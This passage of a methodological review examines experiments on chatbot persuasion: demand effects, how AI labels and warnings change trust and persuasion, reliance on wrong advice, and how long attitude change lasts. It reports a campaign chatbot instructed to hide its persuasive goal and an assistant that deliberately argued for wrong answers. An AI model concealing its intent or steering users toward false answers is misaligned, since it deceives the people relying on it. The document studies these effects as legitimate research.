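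Costello and colleagues conclude that the AI works mainly by giving people relevant evidence. Their analysis of the conversations in the first experiment supports this. Belief fell by a further 4.9 points when the AI's first message scored one standard deviation higher on factual rebuttal, while building rapport made almost no difference. Participants whose belief had fallen also tended to credit facts and logic when asked what had persuaded them. These answers are weaker evidence against demand effects, because someone who lowered her rating to be helpful would probably also cite the AI's facts as her reason.

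### Is 3.8 points a ceiling on demand?

Costello and colleagues designed the version without facts to test whether evidence matters, but it can also help to estimate demand. Participants read the same instructions as in the standard version. They then talked to an AI that disagreed with them, and answered the same final question. If the researchers' expectations were equally obvious in both versions, the demand effect should be about the same size in both. The fall without facts can be written as:

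*3.8 = demand effect + regression and other drift + real persuasion without facts*

If neither of the last two terms is negative, the demand effect is at most 3.8 points. Based on the unrelated chat in the second experiment, drift seems to account for about 1.4 of those points, leaving at most 2.4 for demand. About 7 of the 10.9 points in the standard version would then be real persuasion. But the 3.8 is an estimate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.4 to 6.3.

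The assumption that demand is equal in both versions may be wrong. A detailed rebuttal might make it clearer to participants that their belief is supposed to fall, while repeated appeals to think of the victims might lead them to think the study is about empathy. None of the questions that Costello and colleagues list asks participants what they thought the researchers expected.

Good arguments could also make it easier for participants to give the answer the researcher seems to want. Someone who wants to seem reasonable can lower her rating after hearing evidence, but might feel gullible doing so after hearing a story. She would then show a larger demand effect in the standard version, which the experiment cannot distinguish from persuasion by facts.

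Emotional appeals might also have annoyed people and made them hold on to their beliefs. If annoyance raised ratings by 3 points, the ceiling would be 6.8 points instead of 3.8. The analysis of the conversations gives slight support for this. One statistical model linked appeals to harm and empathy with smaller falls in belief, but another found no clear relationship.

The version that announced the AI's goal provides a separate check. If participants were trying to do what the researchers wanted, knowing the goal in advance should have increased the fall, but the fall was 1.8 points smaller. The interval allows for an increase of at most about 2.5 points. This shows that the announcement adds little, but not how much demand there was to begin with, because people in the standard version could work out the AI's goal from its first reply. Some people may also resist when they learn that someone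 wants to change their minds, which would hide any extra demand.

Politeness towards the chatbot is a less likely explanation. The AI that only informed people was much less warm than the standard one (1.4 standard deviations lower on rapport), yet it reduced belief about as much. The version without facts reduced belief far less, although it was as warm as the standard one. People who trusted AI more beforehand changed their minds more, which could reflect either persuasion or a wish to agree. But when Costello and colleagues pooled their second experiment with two earlier ones, the effect was still 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average.

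The size of individual changes also makes it less likely that participants changed their answers mainly to please the researcher. The average first rating was above 80, so a participant could be polite by lowering her rating a few points and still report that she believed the theory. In the standard version, 16.5 percent of those who started above the midpoint ended below it, compared with 5.7 percent in the version without facts.

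Demand could still differ somewhat between versions. For the versions that resembled the standard one, a difference had to be about 6 to 7 points, more than half of the entire effect, for the experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. A 3-point difference in demand would probably have gone undetected.

The researchers also chose most of the analyses after seeing the data, including the credible intervals in the table, the study of the AI's arguments and the pooled analysis of trust. The comparison between facts and no facts is better supported because the preregistered analysis gives the same difference of 7.2 points, but nobody planned to use that comparison as a limit on demand effects.

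As a rough outside check, the meta-analysis by Coles and colleagues found an average demand effect of 0.21 SD. First ratings in the second experiment had a standard deviation of 15 points, so that effect would be about 3 points. The upper end of the expected range, 0.89 SD, would be about 13 points, as large as the chatbot's whole effect. Demand that strong is possible, but it would be hard to reconcile with the small fall in ratings in the version without facts. Demand most plausibly contributed a few points at most, though 3.8 points is too precise an upper limit.

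### Comparing two persuasive conversations

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth use a simple equation to show when demand biases a comparison:

*measured difference = true difference + demand in group A − demand in group B*

If group B has an unrelated chat, the last term is probably close to zero. If both groups talk to an AI that argues against their beliefs, the two demand terms may largely cancel.

Participants would also find it hard to create such a difference on purpose, because each person sees only one version. To produce the gap between the versions with and without facts, they would have to realise that another version existed and guess which one the researchers expected to work better. Mummolo and Peterson make a similar point about survey experiments in general.

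The defence fails if the two versions give participants different ideas of what the researcher wants. De Quidt and his co-authors illustrate this with a participant who would normally give a stranger $4 out of $10, whether or not the stranger knows about the choice. If the stranger knows, the participant assumes the researcher wants generosity, so she gives $5. If the stranger doesn't know, the participant assumes the researcher wants selfishness, so she gives nothing. The researcher measures a $5 effect, although the true effect is zero.

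Participants could also be more inclined to answer to please the researcher after a long conversation than after a short message, a comparison Hackenburg and colleagues made, because a chatbot that keeps answering objections may make the study's aim more obvious. Length alone may not matter much, since Costello and colleagues roughly halved the AI's text without reducing its effect, but the back-and-forth still could.

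Demand effects are also less likely to cancel out when each person experiences several conditions and can compare them. In the Hong Kong study of moral judgments, for example, every participant talked to both a persuasive chatbot and a neutral one, and the contrast could have made the persuasive one's purpose easier to spot.

### Cover stories, guesses and hidden goals

Researchers often try to prevent demand effects with a cover story. Mummolo and Peterson describe a researcher who studied racial attitudes but told participants the study was about people and places in the news. They argue that such deception is often unnecessary, because revealing the hypothesis made little difference in their experiments.

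A cover story is also unlikely to work for long with persuasive chatbots. Participants in the conspiracy study read that the AI was neutral, and then it told them that their belief was false. Calling the AI neutral may also make people trust it more, which is a different problem. Belief fell by 9.1 points even when participants knew the AI's goal, so researchers can probably disclose the goal and still measure a substantial effect.

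Hiding the study's goal can work better when the treatment is subtle, such as a slight slant in an AI's answers to ordinary questions. To remove cues about the goal entirely, researchers would have to study people who do not know they are in an experiment, which creates serious ethical problems. One field experiment with unannounced AI persuasion did this.

Many researchers ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but a correct guess does not show that the participant acted on it. In the experiments by Woodley and colleagues, people learned the hypothesis and answered as they would have anyway. Whether participants guess correctly also depends on the question's format, because picking a hypothesis from a list is easier than writing one unprompted.

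Removing everyone who guessed the study's purpose can make the results worse. Someone who has just changed her mind may conclude that the study was about persuasion. Excluding her would remove people the chatbot really persuaded and leave two groups that are no longer comparable. Mummolo and Peterson avoided this by using guesses from one experiment to divide people up in the next. In a chatbot study, it would be more useful to keep everyone in the analysis and compare guesses across versions. If people who heard facts and people who heard stories gave similar guesses, it would be more reasonable to assume that demand effects cancel out between the versions.

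*Low Hopes, High Expectations*, a review of method sections in two psychology journals, found that these sections very often omitted whether researchers had asked participants about their suspicions.

de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude that good design is normally enough, and that pushing answers in both directions works well when doubts remain. Their review concerns mainly economics, where researchers can describe a task in abstract terms and pay people according to their choices. A study of persuasion has to let participants hear the argument, and it usually pays them the same whatever they answer. It therefore has more reason to push answers both ways. The main cost is precision. With 400 participants, a researcher would have four groups of 100 instead of two groups of 200, which makes the standard error of each limit about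 1.4 times as large as that of a simple comparison.

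## What participants are told about the AI, and how trust is measured

Researchers usually tell participants something about a chatbot before they use it, such as that it is neutral or that it may be wrong. Participants who believe this may weigh the same arguments differently, which is called an expectation effect. For example, someone told that an AI is neutral may accept its figures more readily and really change her mind. This differs from a demand effect, in which participants try to please the researcher by reporting a change that did not happen.

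Warning participants that a chatbot is biased may make them more sceptical of its arguments, but it may also suggest that the researchers hope to see them resist. Either way, their attitude ratings will change less.

An expectation effect makes a study's estimate of a chatbot's influence misleading when the study gives participants a belief that ordinary users lack, or corrects one that they hold. But if most users already believe that the chatbot is impartial, a study that describes it as impartial will give a realistic estimate.

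### Sham systems and suggested motives

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) showed in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* that the description of an AI can act as a placebo. They had 369 people solve word puzzles online. One group read that an AI would watch them through their webcams and adjust the difficulty to suit them, another that it would adjust the difficulty to their mistakes, and a third that they would get no help. In fact, there was no AI. Both AI descriptions made people expect to do better, but error rates did not differ significantly. In a second experiment, 100 people solved puzzles with and without the supposed webcam AI. They rated their own performance higher with it, again without a significant difference in errors.

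A study that only asked people how well they did would have found a benefit from software that did nothing. Kosch and colleagues recommend comparing a new system with a sham described in the same way, so that both groups expect the same thing. They searched computing research for work on placebo effects, and only four of the 27 relevant studies had used such a control.

This solution does not fully carry over to persuasion. In the puzzle experiments, expectations raised people's self-ratings on their own, so subtracting a sham group's ratings would remove the effect. But the belief that a chatbot is neutral can affect opinions only once the chatbot starts to argue. If the comparison group reads the same introduction and then chats about gardening, its opinions will not change, even though the introduction is making the arguments more convincing in the other group. To measure the introduction's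 effect, researchers have to vary the introduction and keep the chatbot the same.

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) varied how they introduced a chatbot that, according to MIT News, offered mental health support. The introduction suggested that the chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. People who perceived it as caring also found it more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. Participants' existing attitudes may explain some of this. The researchers chose the introductions, but participants decided what to believe, and those who already liked AI may have been readier to see the chatbot as caring.

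### Warnings about bias and intent

More recent experiments have tested whether an introduction can change persuasion itself. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, surveyed 2,144 Americans who each held an economic misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 spent three rounds of conversation trying to correct it. Beforehand, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four introductions:

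| Introduction | Fall in agreement (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| AI systems can be biased, with no direction given | Not significantly weakened by party bias, so larger than in the two rows below | |
| The training data favour the party you oppose | 0.93 | 23% (9–35%) |
| The same, plus details and a photo linking OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, to that party | 0.86 | 28% (16–40%) |

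Both partisan warnings, which accused the AI of taking the other side, reduced persuasion significantly more than the general warning, which reminded people that AI can be biased. Among people who had strongly held the misconception, 34.4 percent of those given no warning gave it up entirely, compared with 22.1 percent of those given the heaviest warning.

The percentages probably understate how much the warnings reduced persuasion. Participants had to agree with the misconception at least moderately to be included, so part of the 1.20-point fall is regression to the mean, which happens with or without a warning. If regression accounted for 0.20 points, the chatbot's own effect would be 1.00 point without a warning and 0.66 with the heaviest one, a reduction of 34 percent rather than 28.

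The transcripts give some evidence that this was more than a demand effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison had a language model compare pairs of conversations and judge which participant argued more. People who had read the heaviest warning wrote more and argued more, and did so before giving their final rating. That looks like real resistance, although people who thought the researchers wanted resistance might also have argued.

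Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared a simple AI label with a warning about intent. 1,500 UK adults talked to a campaign's chatbot about one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no label and by 13.1 points with a prominent label. It rose by only 6.3 points when participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal.

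The label probably had no effect because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. Afterwards, 98 to 99 percent of each group said they had talked to an AI, and nearly 30 percent of the unlabelled group wrongly remembered seeing a label.

The effect of disclosing intent is harder to reconcile with *Just the Facts*, where announcing the AI's goal reduced the drop in belief in a conspiracy theory by only 1.8 points. Perhaps people can tell at once that a chatbot is meant to persuade them when it contradicts them, but can mistake a campaign's chatbot that offers facts about a policy for just a source of information. The order to conceal the goal may also have offended people more than the goal itself. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested all parts of the disclosure together, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of each part.

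A warning can reduce persuasion without revealing anything about the particular chatbot. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. The warning reduced persuasion by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment, in which 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with a chatbot. In the second, with 1,216 people and 15 political questions, the reduction was 3.2 points, though the interval around that estimate just reached zero. Also telling participants which side the AI would take made almost no further difference.

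Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48 percent overall (95 percent interval, 37 to 60 percent), but this figure depends on how they combined the results. When they pooled the effects in points instead of percentages, warnings reduced persuasion by 2.1 points. Opinions in the control groups had shifted by an average of 8.4 points, so this is a reduction of 25 percent. The two calculations weight the topics and studies differently, so the true percentage is less certain than the interval indicates.

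The chatbot also argued against each person's first answer unless that answer was near the middle of the scale, so regression to the mean inflates the raw shifts, as in the Hong Kong study of moral judgments. Regression to the mean should not bias the difference in points between people who received a warning and people who did not.

If the British result holds, two studies of the same chatbot could report effects that differ by a factor of two because of one paragraph in the instructions.

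### The same replies labelled AI or human

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants were led to believe they were talking to another participant, while others believed they were talking to an AI. People argued back less when they thought their partner was an AI, and they were more likely to adopt its view. In pilot studies, participants had described AI as having fixed positions or no real opinions, which would make arguing with it seem pointless.

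Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found no such difference. They had 955 people discuss either a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject, and told some that their partner was an AI and others that it was an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs, and the label had no significant effect. A further test strongly favoured a statistical model without the label, but that model also left out the AI's writing style and several interaction terms, so the result is weaker evidence about the label alone.

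*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), a study of 554 people, found that confidence in a Covid conspiracy theory fell more when participants believed they were talking to a person (about 13 points) than when they believed they were talking to an AI (about 7 points). Confidence rose by just under 1 point after an unrelated chat.

| Study | Supposed human partner | Topic | More persuasive label | Arguing back |
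|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomaino | Another participant | Everyday opinions | AI | Less with "AI" |
| Boissin and colleagues | An expert | Conspiracy theories and other unsupported beliefs | No clear difference | No clear difference in argumentative wording |
| Ballot and colleagues | A student, a journalist or a trainee social worker | Covid conspiracy theories | Human | No clear difference in self-reports |

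Disbelief could have hidden an effect of the human label in the study by Boissin and colleagues. Of the people told they were talking to an expert, 45 percent later described their partner as human and 21 percent suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell. If the label adds 6 points for those who believe it, as the Covid study suggests, and only the 45 percent believed it, the average difference would be 2.7 points, which a study of this size could easily miss. If everyone except the 21 percent believed it, the difference would be 4.7 points, which the study would probably have detected. Boissin and colleagues still found no difference after removing the people who suspected an AI.

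Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. They could only do this in the human-label group, so the two groups were no longer fully comparable. About 180 people remained in that group, and their ratings fell by an average of 13 points, compared with 7 in the AI group. If the 87 had not changed their minds at all, including them would reduce the human-label group's average fall to about 9 points. If they had responded like the AI group, the average would be about 11. The exclusions could therefore account for between a third and most of the human label's advantage. The excluded people's first ratings were similar to those of the rest, but this does not show that they were equally easy to persuade.

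The choice of human partner may help explain Tomaino's result. An AI probably seems better informed than a stranger taking the same survey, but not necessarily than an expert or a journalist. This explains the two conspiracy studies less well, because an expert should have at least as large an advantage over an AI as a student does.

Differences in topic explain the results of all three studies somewhat better. No fact can settle when it is best to exercise, so a person's own objections may matter a great deal. With conspiracy theories, the AI's evidence seems to account for most of the persuasion, so differences in how much people argue would matter less. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are especially wary of AI on health, and that public opinion of AI may have worsened since the earlier study. Their participants did rate the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, but gave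 these ratings after the conversation, so being persuaded may have made a partner seem more neutral.

Arguing less may not have made Tomaino's participants easier to persuade, since people who are starting to agree have less to argue about. Researchers could test this by asking a random half of participants to raise objections. Using the same chatbot and the same human labels for both opinions and conspiracy theories would show whether the topic explains the disagreement.

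### What a trust rating measures

Many studies also ask participants how much they trust AI, but these ratings do not always change in line with how much the AI persuades them. Orchinik and Rand's warning clearly reduced persuasion, but trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the heaviest warning reduced persuasion by 0.22 SD and general trust in chatbots by 0.10 SD.

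Orchinik and Rand see the small change in general trust as a good sign, because their warning did not turn people against AI as a whole. Someone can reasonably distrust a chatbot on housing policy and still trust AI to convert a recipe. But measuring only general trust would have missed most of the warning's effect.

Asking about the particular chatbot is more relevant, but participants may have little to base their answer on. After a pleasant chat about an unfamiliar subject, a participant can tell that the chatbot was fluent and friendly, but not whether it was right. Her rating may reflect how much she liked it or what she expected. In the mental health study, for example, people gave the same chatbot different trust ratings depending on the motives they saw in it.

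A better test is to record whether people follow the AI's advice, which researchers call reliance. Reliance is appropriate when people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Measuring whether reliance is appropriate requires questions with known answers.

### Following an AI that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured both reliance and trust. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

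The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, that answer was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. In some groups, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

The table gives the percentage who switched on the fifth question. The third experiment left out the assistant that was right half the time.

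| Experiment | Correct answers shown? | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: 123 people, unsure of their answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second: 128 people, unsure of their answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third: 106 people, sure of their answer and correct | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
| Third: 97 people, sure of their answer and correct | No | 38% | | 48% |

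People who saw the correct answers relied less on an assistant with a bad record. People without that feedback followed good and bad assistants about equally often, and the difference between 38 and 48 percent could be due to chance. The third experiment's result is the most worrying. The assistant's last answer was always wrong, and nearly half of the people without feedback gave up a correct answer they had been sure of to follow it, even though the assistant had been wrong every time.

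The first experiment also shows a gap between trust and reliance. Participants rated how likely they would be to follow the assistant's advice in a real situation. The assistant that had never been right scored 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the one that had always been right. Yet 61 percent had just followed the bad assistant's advice on the last question.

This gap is probably smaller than it looks. Participants were very unsure of their last answer, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40 percent would have switched by chance. Participants also gave their ratings after seeing the fifth correct answer, so they had more evidence than when they decided. However, an adviser that is always wrong on two-choice questions is as useful as one that is always right, because the other option must be correct, so someone who had fully learned the pattern would never have followed the adviser.

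Participants' ratings sometimes differed when their behaviour did not. In the second experiment, people who got no feedback thought the always-right assistant had made fewer mistakes than the never-right one (3.0 against 4.0 on a 7-point scale), yet they followed the two equally often. A study that measured only reliance would have missed that people noticed a difference between the assistants.

In the first experiment, people who noticed the never-right assistant's errors rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). A low trust rating therefore does not show that someone has recognised that an AI is working against them.

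People resisted wrong advice mainly when they already had a good idea of the answer, but people usually ask for advice when they are unsure. Across the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that true claims were only about 1 percentage point more persuasive than false ones for people who were 50 percent confident, and about 17 percentage points more persuasive for people who were 90 percent confident.

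High expectations of AI could explain why people relied on the assistant so heavily from the start. In the fourth experiment, 83 percent of people who disagreed with an AI on the first question adopted its answer, compared with 50 percent for a human adviser, even though the instructions warned everyone that the adviser might be wrong. The third experiment suggests that expectations were only part of the reason. Some participants saw only the AI's recommended answer, and 17 percent switched on the last question, compared with 42 percent of those who had a conversation with the AI. If high expectations had been enough, the recommendation alone should have worked nearly as well as the conversation.

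Participants in the first three experiments were students at one American university, and they earned nothing extra for correct answers. People with money or health at stake might check advice more carefully. The questions were factual, so the results may not apply to politics, where people have stronger commitments and often cannot look up a correct answer.

### When trust rises and judgment gets worse

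Suppose a company makes its assistant friendlier. Users of each version answer 100 two-choice questions, and the assistant's advice is right on 70 of them. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Original assistant | Friendlier assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating (1–7) | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Right advice followed | 56 of 70 (80%) | 63 of 70 (90%) |
| Wrong advice followed | 12 of 30 (40%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
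| All advice followed | 68 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
| Correct final answers | 56 + 18 = 74 | 63 + 6 = 69 |

Trust rises by one point and people follow more of the AI's advice, but they get 5 fewer answers right. They gain 7 correct answers by accepting more right advice and lose 12 by accepting more wrong advice. Counting how often people follow the AI would have been as misleading as the trust rating.

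The number of correct answers can also mislead, because it depends on how accurate the AI is. If the assistant were right 95 percent of the time and people behaved the same way, correct answers would rise from 79 with the original version to between 86 and 87 with the friendlier one. The friendlier version gives better results whenever the AI is right more than 80 percent of the time, yet its users are worse at telling good advice from bad at any level of accuracy. People follow right advice 40 percentage points more often than wrong advice with the original assistant, but only 10 points more often with the friendlier one. To detect this, a study has to deliberately include some wrong advice and report separately how often people follow right and wrong advice.

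## Measuring again after days, weeks or months

Most of the ratings discussed so far came within minutes of the conversation. At that point, participants still remember the chatbot's best arguments, may be in a good mood after a pleasant exchange, and know they are in the middle of a study about the topic. In a delayed follow-up, researchers repeat the question days, weeks or months later, when these influences should be weaker.

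A good mood rarely lasts beyond the day, and after two months few people can recall an argument in detail, so an effect that lasts that long probably doesn't depend on either. Participants' wish to please the researcher should also matter less, because one question in a later survey gives few hints about what the researcher expects. But if the same researchers send the invitation, some participants will recognise them and remember what the chatbot was arguing for, so the wish to please may still affect their answers.

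People may also still remember their earlier answers after a delay. Someone who rated a policy 52 after the chat may repeat 52 a week later to be consistent, even if her opinion has drifted back to 40. Subtracting a comparison group's results doesn't remove this problem, because its members remember answers that no chatbot had shifted. A researcher could avoid it by skipping the immediate rating for a random part of the sample.

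Demand effects in the first measurement make persuasion look less durable than it is. In the invented study from the first section, about 2 of the original 9 points, or 22 percent, would remain at a follow-up months later. But only 7 of the 9 points were real change, so 29 percent of the real change lasted.

Regression to the mean can make persuasion look more durable than it is, which may be why the effects in the Hong Kong study of moral judgments did not fade over two weeks.

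### The share that remains

Persistence is a ratio:

*share remaining = later effect ÷ immediate effect*

When researchers calculate how much of an effect lasts, they should measure both the immediate and the later effect against a comparison group, using only people who answered both times. Suppose the immediate effect is 10 points in the full sample but 8 points among the people who later return, and the later effect in that group is 4 points. Dividing 4 by 10 gives 40 percent, but the people who returned kept 50 percent of their immediate effect (4 of 8 points).

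In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues calculated how much of the immediate effect remained after one month, using only conversations with GPT-4o and people who answered both times. The share was 36 percent for conversations about ten policy issues and 42 percent for conversations about a much wider range of issues. Both later effects were clearly above zero (*p* < 0.001). The immediate effect on the ten issues was about 9 points in the full sample, so a little over 3 points probably remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues reasonably call these changes durable, though more than half of the effect had gone.

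The ratio of the later effect to the immediate effect is less certain than either effect. Suppose the immediate effect is 10 points with a standard error of 1, and the later effect is 4 points with a standard error of 1.5. The relative errors are 10 and 37.5 percent. If the two errors are independent, the ratio has a relative error of √(0.10² + 0.375²), or about 39 percent. The estimate that 40 percent of the effect remains then has a 95 percent interval from about 10 to 70 percent. If the immediate effect is close to zero, the ratio can take almost any value.

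People often want to turn such a ratio into a half-life, the time an effect takes to shrink by half. If decay is exponential, meaning that the effect loses the same proportion of its size every day, then:

*share remaining = (½)^(days ÷ half-life)*

With 40 percent of the initial attitude change remaining after 30 days, the half-life is 30 × ln 2 ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.4), or about 23 days. The interval from 10 to 70 percent corresponds to half-lives from 9 to 58 days.

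Assuming exponential decay is the bigger problem. The table shows two invented effects that both start at 10 points and are at 4 points after 30 days.

| Days after the conversation | Exponential decay | Quick drop, then a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 8.1 | 4 |
| 30 | 4 | 4 |
| 90 | 0.6 | 4 |
| 180 | 0.04 | 4 |

Researchers who measure attitudes only right after the session and a month later cannot tell an effect that fades gradually and has almost vanished by six months from one that drops within the first week and then stays level. A quick drop is plausible, because participants' good mood and wish to please should both lose much of their influence soon after the session ends.

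In the follow-up to the debating contest, 1.9 of the original 12.9 points, or 15 percent, remained after five to ten months. With a half-life of 23 days, only about 1 percent would remain after five months, so the decline may have slowed toward a plateau. This comparison is only suggestive, because the contest involved different AI systems and participants.

A more realistic formula would have a lasting part and a temporary part that decays exponentially. That formula has three unknowns (the size of each part and the half-life), so a researcher needs three measurements after the conversation to fit it and a fourth to check whether it is right.

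### Two estimates from one election experiment

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on AI persuasion before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, 2,306 people rated their preference from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump), talked for about eight minutes with an AI that supported one of the two, and rated their preference again. There was no neutral conversation, and the treatment effect is the difference between people who talked to the pro-Trump AI and those who talked to the pro-Harris AI, about 3 points.

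More than a month later, 84 percent of participants answered again. Lin and colleagues report that about a third of the effect remained. They based this figure on how well each person's immediate change predicted their change at the follow-up, not on a comparison of the two groups. The estimated slope was 0.34 (95 percent confidence interval, 0.23 to 0.44), where 1 would mean people kept all of their immediate change and 0 would mean they kept none.

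This method counts every change in a person's rating, including regression to the mean. A voter whose first rating happened to be too low would tend to give higher ones both after the conversation and a month later. Her immediate change would then predict her later change even if the AI had no effect on her.

Lin and colleagues adjust for the first rating, but this doesn't solve the problem. If every pair of the three ratings has the same correlation, *r*, the adjusted slope is *r* ÷ (1 + *r*) even without any persuasion. That is 0.33 when *r* is 0.5 and 0.47 when *r* is 0.9, so a slope of 0.34 is weak evidence that persuasion lasted. In their simulations, the method recovered the true persistence every time, but the first two ratings contained no chance error, so every immediate change was a real effect of the treatment.

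Comparing the two groups at the follow-up avoids this problem. By that measure, 26 percent of the original effect on candidate preference remained, which is less than one point on the scale and not significantly different from zero. Lin and colleagues correctly point out that a comparison of groups has little power to detect such a small effect, so the experiment can't show whether a quarter of the effect lasted or none of it.

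The results for voting intentions show how noisy these ratios are. Immediately after the conversation, the pro-Harris AI had raised intended votes for Harris by 3.1 percentage points compared with the pro-Trump AI, and the pro-Trump AI had raised intended votes for Trump by 2.2 points. At the follow-up, the differences were 3.0 points for Harris and 0.04 for Trump. By these estimates, nearly all of the first effect lasted and almost none of the second, a contrast more likely due to chance than to arguments for Harris having longer-lasting effects.

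The immediate effects in Canada and Poland were much larger. Depending on the candidate, the AI raised intended votes by 8 to 10 percentage points in Canada and by 6 to 9 points in Poland. Lin and colleagues report a follow-up only for the American experiment, so nobody knows how long these larger effects lasted.

A journal reviewer of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* noted that people who agree to spend several minutes talking to a chatbot may be unusually open to its arguments. In the peer review file, Rand accepted this point and added it to the paper's discussion. A follow-up can't fix this problem, because it measures the same willing people again.

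The reviewer also counted more than 40 models of outcomes in the supplement and wanted a correction for multiple statistical tests. Rand at first replied that the study had only a few main outcomes, all preregistered, but the published version includes corrected values. The slopes remain clearly significant after the correction. The corrected value for the lasting effect on votes for Harris, which was not a preregistered outcome, is exactly at the usual threshold of 0.05.

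Another request was for evidence of real behaviour, such as turnout or donations. The researchers had told participants about the study's purpose before the election so that the study would not affect their votes. The only evidence available was therefore what participants said they would do.

### Eighteen weeks after a chat about selling kidneys

*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Waterloo, has the most follow-ups of any study in this section. Americans rated how they felt about a legal market in kidneys on a scale from 1 to 9. Most then exchanged a few messages with GPT-3.5, which argued in favour, while the control group wrote a paragraph about their own views. After excluding people who typed gibberish or one-word answers, the study had 632 participants, who rated the idea again a few minutes later and then after one,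 seven and eighteen weeks.

The table gives the difference in attitude change between everyone who talked to the chatbot and the control group.

| Time after the conversation | People still taking part | Difference from control (SD units) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few minutes | 632 | 0.42 | < 0.001 |
| One week | 499 | 0.26 | 0.014 |
| Seven weeks | 449 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Eighteen weeks | 350 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

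Sheen concludes that the chatbot changed attitudes for months. The evidence is that people who had talked to it were still more favourable at eighteen weeks than at the start (4.27 against 3.95, *p* = 0.012), while the control group had not changed significantly (3.57 against 3.61). But a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other do not show that the two changes differed significantly. They differed by 0.36 points. The test result implies a standard error of about 0.25 and a 95 percent interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.85. That interval includes both zero and the immediate effect of about 0.6 points, so the effect could have disappeared completely or not faded at all.

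The thesis's seven-week results are far too close to show which kind of argument lasts longest. The thesis also suggests that stories did, because only the people who had heard stories differed significantly from their starting point. Their attitudes had changed by 0.22 SD (*p* = 0.045), compared with 0.19 SD (*p* = 0.08) for people who had heard arguments about the greatest overall benefit.

The estimates fall quickly and then level off, but this is weak evidence of a plateau because the true effect could easily be zero at both later measurements. The last estimate may also be too low, since the thesis's test statistic implies about 0.18 SD rather than 0.13. Each row of the table includes fewer people than the one before, so dividing one row by another does not give the share of the effect that the same people kept.

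A second experiment, with 867 people and GPT-4o, added free trade as a topic and repeated the question after one week. Again, people who had talked to the chatbot were more favourable than at the start (*p* ≤ 0.001 for both kinds of argument), and Sheen describes the effect as long-term. But the control group had also become slightly more favourable, which a study without one would have missed. The difference between the groups had fallen from 0.36 to 0.13 SD and was no longer significant (*p* = 0.10).

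In this experiment, Sheen also tested whether lasting change depends on memory, by asking people a week later how vividly they remembered the conversation and having them write down one of the arguments. Attitude change was weakly correlated with how vivid people's memories were (0.12) and essentially uncorrelated with how accurate they were (−0.01). So the change that remained doesn't seem to have required remembering the chatbot's arguments. The correlation with vividness could also arise because changing one's mind makes a conversation more memorable.

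### Who comes back

Many participants drop out of long follow-ups. In the first kidney experiment, only 55 percent were left after eighteen weeks. Dropout makes any estimate less precise. It also biases the comparison if attrition is differential, meaning that the groups lose different numbers or kinds of people. For example, someone who found a persuasive chatbot irritating may ignore the next invitation, while nobody in the control group has that reason to leave. The people who remain in the persuasion group would then look more persuaded than the whole group was.

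Sheen writes that attrition seemed to be related to people's initial views on kidney markets, and argues that this probably made the effects look smaller because supporters have less room to move. That argument holds only if supporters were more likely to stay in the study. It also matters whether the two groups lost different kinds of people. Judging from the group sizes in the statistical tests, about 61 percent of the control group and 54 percent of the chatbot group answered at eighteen weeks. That gap could be due to chance, but it still makes the final comparison less secure.

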